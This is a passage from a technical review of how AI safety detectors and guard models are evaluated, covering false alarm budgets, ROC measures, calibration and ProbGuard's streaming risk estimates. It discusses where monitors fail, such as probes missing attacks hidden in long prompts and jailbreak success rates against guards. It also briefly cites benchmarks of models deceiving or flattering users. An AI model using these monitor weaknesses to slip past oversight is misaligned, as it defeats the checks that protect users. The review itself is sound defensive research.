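| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

This is close to what an operator wants to know: how much harm gets past the deployed system and how much it inconveniences users. Some of the refusals are correct, so the last column is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. But the counts are very small. If the production version were only as robust as the previous generation, it would still do this well or better about 15% of the time. The researchers have other evidence for the new system, including that nobody found a jailbreak that worked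 on all eight questions.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use explicit weights instead of a budget. They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to misses, and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They choose each probe's threshold on validation data and report the weighted error on separate test data. The validation data contains one set of ordinary requests and one set of attacks, so in practice they choose the threshold that minimises ten times the false alarm rate plus the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, not to individual mistakes. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the weighting implies that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

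The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it because miss rates were extremely high. They publish results for both weights, which show how much the results depend on this choice. The ranks below compare only the 15 detectors that appear in both sets.

| Detector | Weighted error (rank), misses at 5 | Weighted error (rank), misses at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% (1st) | 1.32% (8th) |
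| Rolling attention probe, the one selected | 2.64% (5th) | 0.88% (2nd) |
| Rolling attention probe, 20 heads | 2.74% (6th) | 0.87% (1st) |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% (8th) | 0.94% (joint 3rd) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash drops in the ranking because it gives a verdict rather than a score, so nobody can move its threshold to suit the new weights, as they can with the probes. Many of the gaps between detectors are smaller than the uncertainty. Still, the plain attention probe tied for third despite missing 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts at that setting, which should concern anyone who relies on a single weighted number. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false alarm rate, but found the results confusing because the measure jumped when a detector crossed a limit.

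Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam, uses the budget approach. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that scores every token Beam reads or writes. They set thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe flagged 80% of harmful sessions and 0.98% of harmless ones at the 1% setting, and 94% and 5.44% at the 5% setting.

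### Few items decide the result

Fewer items determine the threshold when the budget is smaller. Alfano and colleagues' validation set contains 3,846 harmless sessions. A 1% budget allows 38 false alarms, but one of 0.1% would allow only three, so the threshold would depend on the few harmless sessions with the highest scores. As a rough rule, the relative error in a measured false alarm rate is one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 10% therefore takes about 100 false alarms, which requires about 100,000 harmless items.

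Three language models used as classifiers raised no false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the 1% setting. The 95% confidence interval for their false alarm rate still extends up to 0.12%, so this test can't confirm that the rate is below 0.1%.

Labelling errors also matter more in the tail. If 0.1% of the items labelled harmless in a test set are really harmful, a good detector will give those items its highest scores, and they will use up a 0.1% false positive limit. The threshold then has to rise, and the measured detection rate falls. When Alfano and colleagues looked at parts of harmful sessions that their probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

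A detector's false positive rate in use may also differ from the budget used to set its threshold. Alfano and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed and tested the same detectors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity.

| Detector | AUC | Partial AUC, false alarms up to 10% | Detection at the 1% setting | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
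| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |

The probe has the highest detection rate, but it raised 15 false alarms while DeepSeek raised one. Partial AUC corrects for this by averaging each detector's detection rate over the same range of actual false alarm rates, and the probe comes last on that measure. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Anyone comparing detection rates should therefore check the false alarm rates on the same test data rather than rely on the setting's name.

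The choice of harmless items matters too. The first two systems in Anthropic's comparison had the same 0.1% setting on WildChat, but one refused about twice as much real traffic as the other. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with at the same WildChat refusal rate, so that rate is a poor guide to how often a chemist's harmless requests would be flagged.

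### When the threshold moves

A result at one threshold is useful only while the operator keeps that threshold. Anthropic went from allowing false alarms on up to 5% of single-turn WildChat questions to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat within a year. A detector's role can also change. Cunningham and colleagues first compared their probe with other classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1%, but then deployed it as the first of two stages, sending about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Because the larger classifier helps decide what to refuse, it is acceptable for the probe to raise many more false alarms. The probe's detection rate at 5.5% is therefore more relevant to that role than its detection rate at 0.1%.

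A detector's performance at one point on the ROC curve is a poor guide to its performance at another. In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 73% of harmful sessions at the 1% setting and Kimi K3 caught 65%. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 was slightly ahead, with 93% against 91%, though that gap may be noise. Results differ between settings partly because these models give whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many items tie. At the 1% setting, Kimi K3 flagged only 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions, because lowering the threshold by one point would have exceeded the budget of 38. Finer scores might have let it use the rest of that budget.

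Partial AUC is a reasonable compromise for a team that knows only roughly how many false alarms it will accept. Over false alarm rates up to 10%, it is 0.54 for A and 0.70 for B, rescaled so that chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Half of that range lies above 5%, far beyond the 0.1% at which Anthropic sets its classifiers. A team with a limit that low should use a much narrower range and collect enough harmless items to measure false alarm rates within it.

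## Do detectors that rank well also give good probabilities?

AUC ignores calibration, so a team that chooses a detector by AUC is assuming either that a detector that ranks well also gives good probabilities, or that recalibration can correct them afterwards. Studies of prompts and finished responses give more support to the second assumption. Most detectors in these studies are overconfident, including some that rank very well. Recalibrating by fitting a single number can remove most of the calibration error, but only if the labelled data resemble the items the detector will later score.

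### Overconfidence in nine guard models

Liu and colleagues provided the first broad evidence in October 2024, when they measured ECE for nine guard models on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

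On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an excellent F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means at most 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate. So either WildGuard was underconfident on many of these prompts, or one of the figures is wrong.

### Thirteen models on the same items

Liu and colleagues tested only guard models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares four guard models with general-purpose language models on the same items. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The items include adversarial prompts, responses to harmful questions, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about minority groups. Each model chooses between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag), and the probabilities it assigns to the two options give a probability of harm.

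The next table shows the general-purpose models. The last column, AURC, measures how well a model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1% of verdicts, the most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. A lower AURC is better.

| Model | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
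| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.300 |
| *Not ranked:* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.048 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | – | – |
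| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.146 | 0.093 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.109 | 0.121 |

Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision. The three models below it in the table are reference points, and gpt-5.4-mini has no ECE because its API does not return token probabilities. Most of these models are small and about two years old, so the table is more useful for comparing measures than for judging current systems.

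OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, but it misses 54% of harmful items. Half of the test items are harmful, and so are 37% of the items it lets through. Its ECE is low because it is less confident, not because it is more accurate. It is right 68% of the time with an average confidence of about 80%, while Gemma-2-9B is right 83% of the time with an average confidence of over 99%. When a model is nearly certain about everything, its ECE roughly equals its error rate, which is 0.173 for Gemma.

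OLMo's lead also depends on pooling the benchmarks, because its errors go in opposite directions on different benchmarks and partly cancel out in the pooled data. Its ECE is 0.446 on BeaverTails, a set of responses, and 0.039 on Aegis. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, OLMo's ECE is 0.172 and Gemma's is 0.171, which is almost the same as Gemma's pooled figure.

OLMo also has the lowest (best) raw log loss, at 0.730, so a team that chose by this measure would pick the model that misses most of the harm. The other five open models score between 1.263 and 2.441. By this proper scoring rule, the raw probabilities of all six models are worse than giving every item a probability of 0.5, which would score 0.693 on a balanced test set. Even Qwen2.5-32B, which is right 86% of the time, has a log loss of 1.534.

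Hu finds OLMo useful when harm is rare because it has the lowest expected loss of the six detectors, but flagging nothing would give an even lower loss in all five settings where OLMo ranks first. For example, if 1% of items are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the loss per item is 0.151 for OLMo and 0.100 for flagging nothing. OLMo's errors also depend on which letter stands for which answer. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "don't flag", OLMo's miss rate on the descriptions of immoral acts fell from 80% to 2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

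The four guard models were better calibrated. This comparison excludes the benchmark of immoral acts, which falls outside the purpose of guard models.

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
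| General-purpose average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |

Here, ranking the detectors by calibration gives nearly the same order as ranking them by error, but WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks that share their names. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### One temperature per model

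Hu then used half of the pooled items to fit one temperature for each of the six open models, and measured ECE on the other half. The figures below are averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0× |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5× |
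| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2× |

All six temperatures are well above 1, which confirms that the models were overconfident. OLMo drops from first to third among the five ranked models, but the gaps between the top four are about as large as the variation between splits. Llama-3.1-8B is still poorly calibrated, and its verdicts carry very little information, since only 52% of the items it flags are harmful.

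Temperature scaling can change decisions a lot at thresholds other than 0.5. Hu emphasises that it leaves every decision unchanged, but this is true only at 0.5. With Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a stated probability of 2% becomes 35%. A user who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag everything at 5% or above. They would let this item through on the raw score but flag it after recalibration. Recalibration therefore matters most to users whose threshold is far from 0.5, as is typical for users of harm detectors.

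### Why "class-conditional ECE" is not a test of calibration

Hu also calculates ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items, which Hu describes as near-perfect calibration, and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo has an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

However, calibration is about the mix of outcomes among items with the same score, and splitting the items by their true label destroys that mix. Detector A from the earlier sections shows the problem. It is perfectly calibrated, and it gives 90 of its 100 harmful items a score of 0.225 and the other 10 a score of 0.0167. With a threshold of 0.5, all 100 count as "safe" verdicts, with confidences of 0.775 and 0.983. Among the harmful items, every one of these verdicts is wrong, so

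ECE on harmful items = 0.9 × 0.775 + 0.1 × 0.983 = 0.80

On harmless items, every verdict is right, and the same calculation gives 0.09. A perfectly calibrated detector therefore seems very poorly calibrated on harmful items and fairly well calibrated on harmless ones. These numbers mostly reflect the miss rate and the false alarm rate, adjusted for confidence. They still show which kind of error a detector makes with confidence, but recalibration cannot bring both numbers to zero unless the detector separates the two classes perfectly.

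The same caution applies to any dataset with only one class. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard's worst ECE, 68.1%, came from a set containing only harmful requests. That figure mainly shows that Llama Guard missed most of them.

### Sending uncertain items to people

A team can let the detector decide the easy cases and send the rest to human reviewers. In Hu's version, the team ranks items by confidence, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. It sends the least confident items to reviewers and measures the error rate on the items the detector decides.

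| Model | Error, all automated | Error, top 80% automated | Error, top 50% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Sending a random half to people would leave the error rate unchanged, so the improvement comes from the ranking. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate falls by two thirds, but OLMo's falls by less than a quarter. Many of OLMo's misses are among its more confident verdicts, so reviewers who see only the uncertain half would not find them. Few services could have people read half their traffic. The 80% column is more realistic, though it still requires people to review one item in five.

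This procedure doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling keeps the confidences in the same order, so the same items go to review.

But it assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. For a team with cost ratio c, the expected loss from leaving an item to the detector is the smaller of c(1 − p) and (1 − c)p. This loss is largest when p equals c, not when p is 0.5. If c is 0.05, the loss is 0.0475 at p = 0.05, 0.025 at p = 0.5 and 0.005 at p = 0.9. Reviewers should therefore start with items near 5%. They can find these items only if the probabilities are calibrated, because an item scored at 2% that should have been at 35% would be in the wrong part of the queue. So recalibration does improve review when misses are much worse than false alarms.

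### When nearly every score is 0 or 1

If a detector gives almost every verdict the same confidence, that confidence is of little use for choosing which items to review. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared two guards that accept both images and text. One writes out its reasoning, while the other, ResponseGuard, gives a probability in one pass without writing anything. Their F1 scores for detecting harmful responses were nearly equal, at 76.6% for the reasoning guard and 77.3% for ResponseGuard.

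Their scores were distributed very differently. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. If harmful and harmless items are tied at 1, no threshold can separate them. This problem doesn't show up in F1 at the default threshold.

Temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. When Na referred the least confident half of the cases onward, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Images were harder than text, but referral reduced their error rate from 20.1% to 8.4%. Na doesn't give ResponseGuard's detection rate at 1% false alarms, so the size of its advantage at that setting is unknown.

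Sampling several chains of thought from the reasoning guard and counting the share that end in "harmful" would probably do little to make its scores finer. When Na resampled the chains, only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of verdicts on images changed, so nearly every item would still score 0 or 1.

The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning itself polarised the scores. Hu's results are also less clear-cut. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B, has a much lower ECE than that model (0.109 against 0.368). But it has a worse AURC than Qwen2.5-7B, despite being slightly more accurate. Here, reasoning seems to have improved the verdicts more than the ranking of their errors.

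### The best ranking and the best Brier score

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ranking and probability scores, covering 13 guard models, including the paper's own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a prompt or response and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It gets a probability by applying a sigmoid function to the difference between the two log-likelihoods, instead of predicting a verdict token and using the usual difference between logits.

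They measure ranking by AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against detection rate. Like AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores. The table shows seven of the 13 models. The fourth column averages the published results for each dataset except PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE, 7 datasets | ECE without PHTest | Brier score | Log loss |
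|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.906 | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.108 | 0.353 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.906 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

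Detectors that rank well tend to give better probabilities, but there are many exceptions. Qwen3Guard 8B is the best of the 13 models at ranking but only sixth on the Brier score, while Llama Guard 3 is ninth on AUPRC and second on the Brier score. The rank correlation between AUPRC and ECE across the models is only 0.32, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. It rises to 0.56 without PHTest.

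PHTest may explain the reversal between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3. It has only harmless items, so it affects the Brier scores but not AUPRC, which requires both harmful and harmless items. Qwen3Guard wrongly flags 19.8% of PHTest and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags 5.2%. If both were nearly certain when they made these mistakes, their Brier scores on PHTest would differ by about 0.15, which is more than Llama Guard 3's lead of 0.10 summed over all seven datasets. Qwen3Guard may therefore have the better Brier score on the six mixed datasets, even though its ECE is still worse.

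Lek and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as unsafe. In this mode, its probabilities are based on a broader definition of "unsafe" than some of the datasets use. This mismatch looks like miscalibration, and a team could correct much of it by recalibrating on examples labelled under its own policy.

The two proper scoring rules also rank some detectors differently. Granite Guardian has a slightly worse Brier score than WildGuard but a much better log loss. Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times Llama Guard 3's, although their Brier scores are fairly close, so Llama Guard 4 must make some mistakes with extreme confidence.

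LLaDA-Guard is the best-calibrated model with or without PHTest, and its ranking is almost as good as the leading model's. But it isn't clear that its scoring method explains its good calibration. When Lek and colleagues had the same model predict a verdict token directly, AUPRC and F1 both fell, but they didn't report that version's calibration.

### A detector trained to be calibrated

TypeSafe AI used reinforcement learning to train Jev, a commercial model, to answer questions with calibrated probabilities, whereas most detectors learn to give the right verdict. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks of misbehaviour by AI models, including compliance with jailbreaks, deception, leaks of private information and flattery of the user's opinions. For each benchmark, they asked Jev a generic yes-or-no question about whether the behaviour was present. The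 median AUC was 0.886 on the 31 benchmarks where they could evaluate this question.

Jev's ECE is 0.047 when these benchmarks are pooled, but the median ECE across individual benchmarks is 0.168. Some of that is small-sample noise. Guo and colleagues measured the noise by repeatedly simulating outcomes as if Jev's probabilities were exactly right, which gave a median ECE of 0.074. In 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the real ECE was above the range that chance would normally produce.

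The main cause is that Jev's average probability doesn't match the base rate of each benchmark. It is too high on some and too low on others, and the errors cancel in the pooled data. A company that uses a detector for one purpose gets the calibration for that purpose, not the pooled average. Hu's ECEs after temperature scaling also come from pooled data, so they may be lower than a user would see on any one kind of content.

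A detector that ranks well can still be useless at the default threshold if its probabilities are too high or too low. Jev had an AUC of 0.953 on one set of prompt injection attacks, which are text inputs meant to hijack a model. Its F1 was 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.928 at a threshold fitted on labelled data.

This repair can work with very few labels. In each of 200 trials per benchmark, Guo and colleagues drew ten labelled items at random, chose the threshold with the best F1 on those ten and measured F1 on the rest. Median F1 rose from 0.706 at the default threshold to 0.793, and a threshold fitted on half the items reached 0.822. But most of the gain came from benchmarks like the one above, where Jev ranked items well but gave scores that were too low. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, fitting a threshold on ten items reduced F1 by 0.025. A team should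 check that the default threshold is a problem before replacing it with one based on ten examples.

Jev's confidence also helps in choosing which cases people should review. If people handle the half of each benchmark where Jev is less confident, the median accuracy of its remaining verdicts rises from 79% to 93%.

### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

Recalibration needs labelled items that resemble those the detector will score. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature to each guard model on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it to their other datasets. Llama Guard's ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but its average over all the prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu's much larger reductions came from fitting and testing on random halves of the same data.

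Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. They gave each guard model a blank input, recorded the probabilities it gave for "safe" and "unsafe", and used these to correct its other scores. This reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models. For the sixth, WildGuard, which gave the blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, the correction raised the average from 14.4% to 24.1%. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can move scores across 0.5 and so change the verdicts.

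Some errors occur because a detector reacts to the prompt when it should judge only the response. Lek and colleagues paired each safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, by 6 points for LLaDA-Guard, and by less than 1 point for NemoGuard, which uses a separate template for responses. Mapping old scores to new ones can't correct this, because a safe refusal and a harmful answer may have the same score.

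Other errors come from missing information. On DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model deceives in pursuit of a goal, adding the model's instructions to Jev's input raised its AUC by 0.05. A monitor inside the company could have those instructions. On a privacy benchmark, adding a list of the secrets the model was supposed to protect raised AUC from 0.79 to 0.95. This second gain is less impressive because the benchmark defines a leak as disclosing something on the list.

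A detector can also give poor probabilities because its question doesn't match the labels. Guo and colleagues' social bias benchmarks label pairs of outputs, such as reference letters for a man and a woman, by whether they differ in a stereotyped way. Jev's generic question didn't capture this well. Its average probability was 0.35, although 90% of the pairs had the bias, and the 10% of verdicts it was most confident in were all wrong. Sending only uncertain items to people would miss these mistakes. Labelled data could correct the average probability, but it would be better to ask about the difference that the labels describe.

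### Applying the Brier split to guard models

The Brier split would separate these problems, which matters because recalibration can remove miscalibration but can't add sharpness. Liu and colleagues, Hu and Na report ECE, and Lek and colleagues add the Brier score, but none of them reports the split. Guo and colleagues report it for Jev, which is a detector but not a conventional guard model. The median Brier score is 0.143, the median miscalibration is 0.039 and the median sharpness is 0.081. These are separate medians, so they don't combine exactly, but ideal recalibration within each benchmark would remove roughly a quarter of the Brier score. Some of the measured miscalibration is noise from small samples, so the real gain would be smaller.

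One of their comparisons shows why the total Brier score isn't enough. They tested Jev and a standard scorer based on GPT-4o-mini against the median rating of five people on 1,360 responses to harmful requests. The Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.053 for Jev and 0.055 for the scorer, but Jev had the better AUC (0.971 against 0.929) and the worse ECE (0.062 against 0.045). A team that planned to recalibrate would probably prefer Jev, although splitting each Brier score into its calibration and discrimination parts would settle the choice.

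Hu released every model's verdict and confidence on every Safety-Flag item, along with the labels, so anyone could calculate the split for these models. The probability of harm is the confidence if the model flagged the item, and one minus the confidence if it didn't. The CORP method then gives miscalibration and sharpness, and difficulty is 0.25 because the test set is balanced.

With about 1,400 items per model, the pooled estimates should be reasonably stable. Estimates for a single benchmark would use only 200 items, but both are worth calculating because pooling can hide miscalibration.

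The published error rates already put a lower limit on sharpness. A verdict divides the items into two groups, flagged and unflagged, and merging a detector's scores into two groups can only reduce sharpness. Let f be the share of items flagged and J the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. On a balanced test set,

Sharpness ≥ J² / [16 × f × (1 − f)]

| Model | Harmful, of flagged items | Harmful, of unflagged items | Minimum sharpness |
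|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 10% | 0.133 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77% | 9% | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 24% | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 15% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82% | 37% | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 34% | 0.003 |

OLMo had the lowest raw ECE of the five ranked models, but the second-lowest minimum sharpness. Even if Gemma's scores carried no information beyond its verdicts, ideal recalibration would lower its Brier score to 0.139. For OLMo to match that, score differences within its flagged items and within its unflagged items would have to add about 1.7 times as much sharpness as its verdicts do. OLMo's poor AURC makes that unlikely.

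## Does the split hold for unfinished outputs and agent actions?

Most of the evidence so far concerns finished texts. People who disagree about whether a finished text is harmful usually disagree about the policy. A response that a model is still writing is uncertain in another way, because the same first ten words can lead to a refusal or to instructions for making a weapon. Likewise, an agent's next command may be routine or the start of a data leak. In these cases the chance of harm, q, can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even for someone who has seen everything so far.

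The Brier split still holds, since its algebra doesn't depend on where the uncertainty comes from, but the best score a detector can achieve changes. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's version of the split, the last term is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of harm, and no detector can remove it. If every partial response in a test set had a 25% chance of ending in harm, the best possible Brier score would be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

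A yes-or-no label discards most of the information about an item's risk. If someone lets the model finish once and labels the result, an item with a 25% risk gets the label "safe" three times out of four. Over thousands of items, the Brier score still rewards honest probabilities with such labels, because it is proper, but a single label is weak evidence of an item's risk. Rounding each risk to the nearest label is worse, because every item at 25% would then count as safe and the best-scoring forecast for all of them would be 0.

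Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured this loss on maths problems, where the outcome is a correct answer. They compared two ways of estimating how often Qwen3-8B solves each of 500 problems. Checking a single sampled answer gave a mean squared error of 0.054, even though the check was perfectly accurate. A small probe trained to predict the success rate gave 0.047. For the chance of at least one success in 64 tries, the error was 0.154 for the single check and 0.013 for the probe. Likewise, if an attacker's prompt has a 25% chance of producing a harmful response, ten independent tries have a 94% chance of producing at least one.

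### Sixteen continuations

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate q by having a model finish the same partial response many times. They build their guard as follows:

1. Give a model a prompt and stop it after a few tokens (5 to 15 in training).
2. Sample 16 separate continuations from that point, each up to 512 tokens long.
3. Have a judge model label each full response as safe or unsafe.
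4. Take the share judged unsafe as the target, so that 4 unsafe responses out of 16 give a target of 0.25.
5. Train the guard to predict that share, using log loss.

The guard takes as input the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, instead of only the token the model chose.

The main test used three models and 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. The guards scored each response after ten tokens. The table shows the average of the nine published results for ProbGuard and for each of seven of its 13 baselines.

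| Guard | "Brier score" against the sampled risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard 8B | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SCM | 0.156 | 0.136 |
| ShieldHead | 0.171 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Linear probe | 0.519 | 0.597 |

ProbGuard has the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It has the best ECE in eight, although the abstract credits it with the best calibration in all nine. (ShieldHead is slightly ahead in the other, with 0.094 against 0.099.)

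Most of the improvement seems to come from the target, not the unusual input. Huang and colleagues also trained a version on ordinary tokens with the same targets. For Qwen3-8B on the PKU dataset, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version and 0.115 for the best baseline.

### What the ProbGuard score leaves out

ProbGuard's "Brier score" compares the guard's probability, p, with the estimated share of unsafe continuations, q, instead of with an outcome of 0 or 1. The expected ordinary Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and ProbGuard's version keeps only (p − q)². Yang and colleagues prove the matching result for a whole dataset. If 4 of 16 continuations are unsafe and the guard gives 0.25, its ProbGuard score is 0, but its expected ordinary score is 0.1875.

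One can estimate the missing part, the average q(1 − q), from Huang and colleagues' check on the number of samples. For Qwen3-8B on the PKU prompts, risks estimated from 16 continuations differed from those estimated from 128 by 0.071 (root mean square). If the 16 were among the 128, sampling noise of that size implies an average q(1 − q) of about 0.09. The comparisons for 8, 32 and 64 continuations imply similar values. Adding this back, with an allowance for noise in the targets, gives ordinary Brier scores of roughly 0.10 for ProbGuard and 0.20 for the best baseline. The gap is still 0.10, but the baseline's score is now twice ProbGuard's instead of eight times. ProbGuard's 0.029 is also not comparable to the 0.085 that Lek and colleagues reported for LLaDA-Guard on finished texts.

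Dropping the irreducible part does help, because it leaves only miscalibration, the information that the guard's score loses, and a little sampling noise. The lost information normally can't be measured because nobody knows each item's q, but repeated continuations provide an estimate of q.

The baselines were also at a disadvantage because several of them, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are designed to judge the text they are given, not its continuation. An opening such as "Sure, here is a short guide to" contains nothing harmful, so a guard can be correct to give it a low score even when the continuation is likely to be harmful, which is what ProbGuard is meant to predict.

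Recalibration would remove part of this disadvantage. Average squared miscalibration is at least the square of the ECE. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, ShieldHead has a Brier score of 0.342 and an ECE of 0.539, so miscalibration accounts for at least 0.291 of its score. Ideal recalibration would lower the score to 0.051 or less. A score of 0.051 would be better than any baseline's raw score on those prompts, but more than three times ProbGuard's. A fairer test would first recalibrate every baseline on sampled risks and would also include a constant forecast of the average risk, which isn't among the 13 baselines and might beat many of them.

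The targets also contain errors. On labelled responses from PKU, the judge model flagged 94.4% of unsafe responses and 5.8% of safe ones. If it makes the same errors on sampled continuations, partial responses that never lead to harm will get an average target of about 0.06. An operator with a cost ratio of 0.05 would then flag nearly everything, even if ProbGuard predicted its targets perfectly.

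Huang and colleagues also tested blocking. Six jailbreak methods succeeded against Qwen3-8B 46% of the time with no guard and 0.75% of the time with a ProbGuard check after ten tokens. The rate was 2.4% with Llama Guard 3, the best baseline, and 9.4% with Qwen3Guard-stream, even though Llama Guard 3's Brier score was more than twice as bad. But the test included only attacks, so the ranking may reflect how readily each guard flags.

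### A 5% false alarm rate over ten steps

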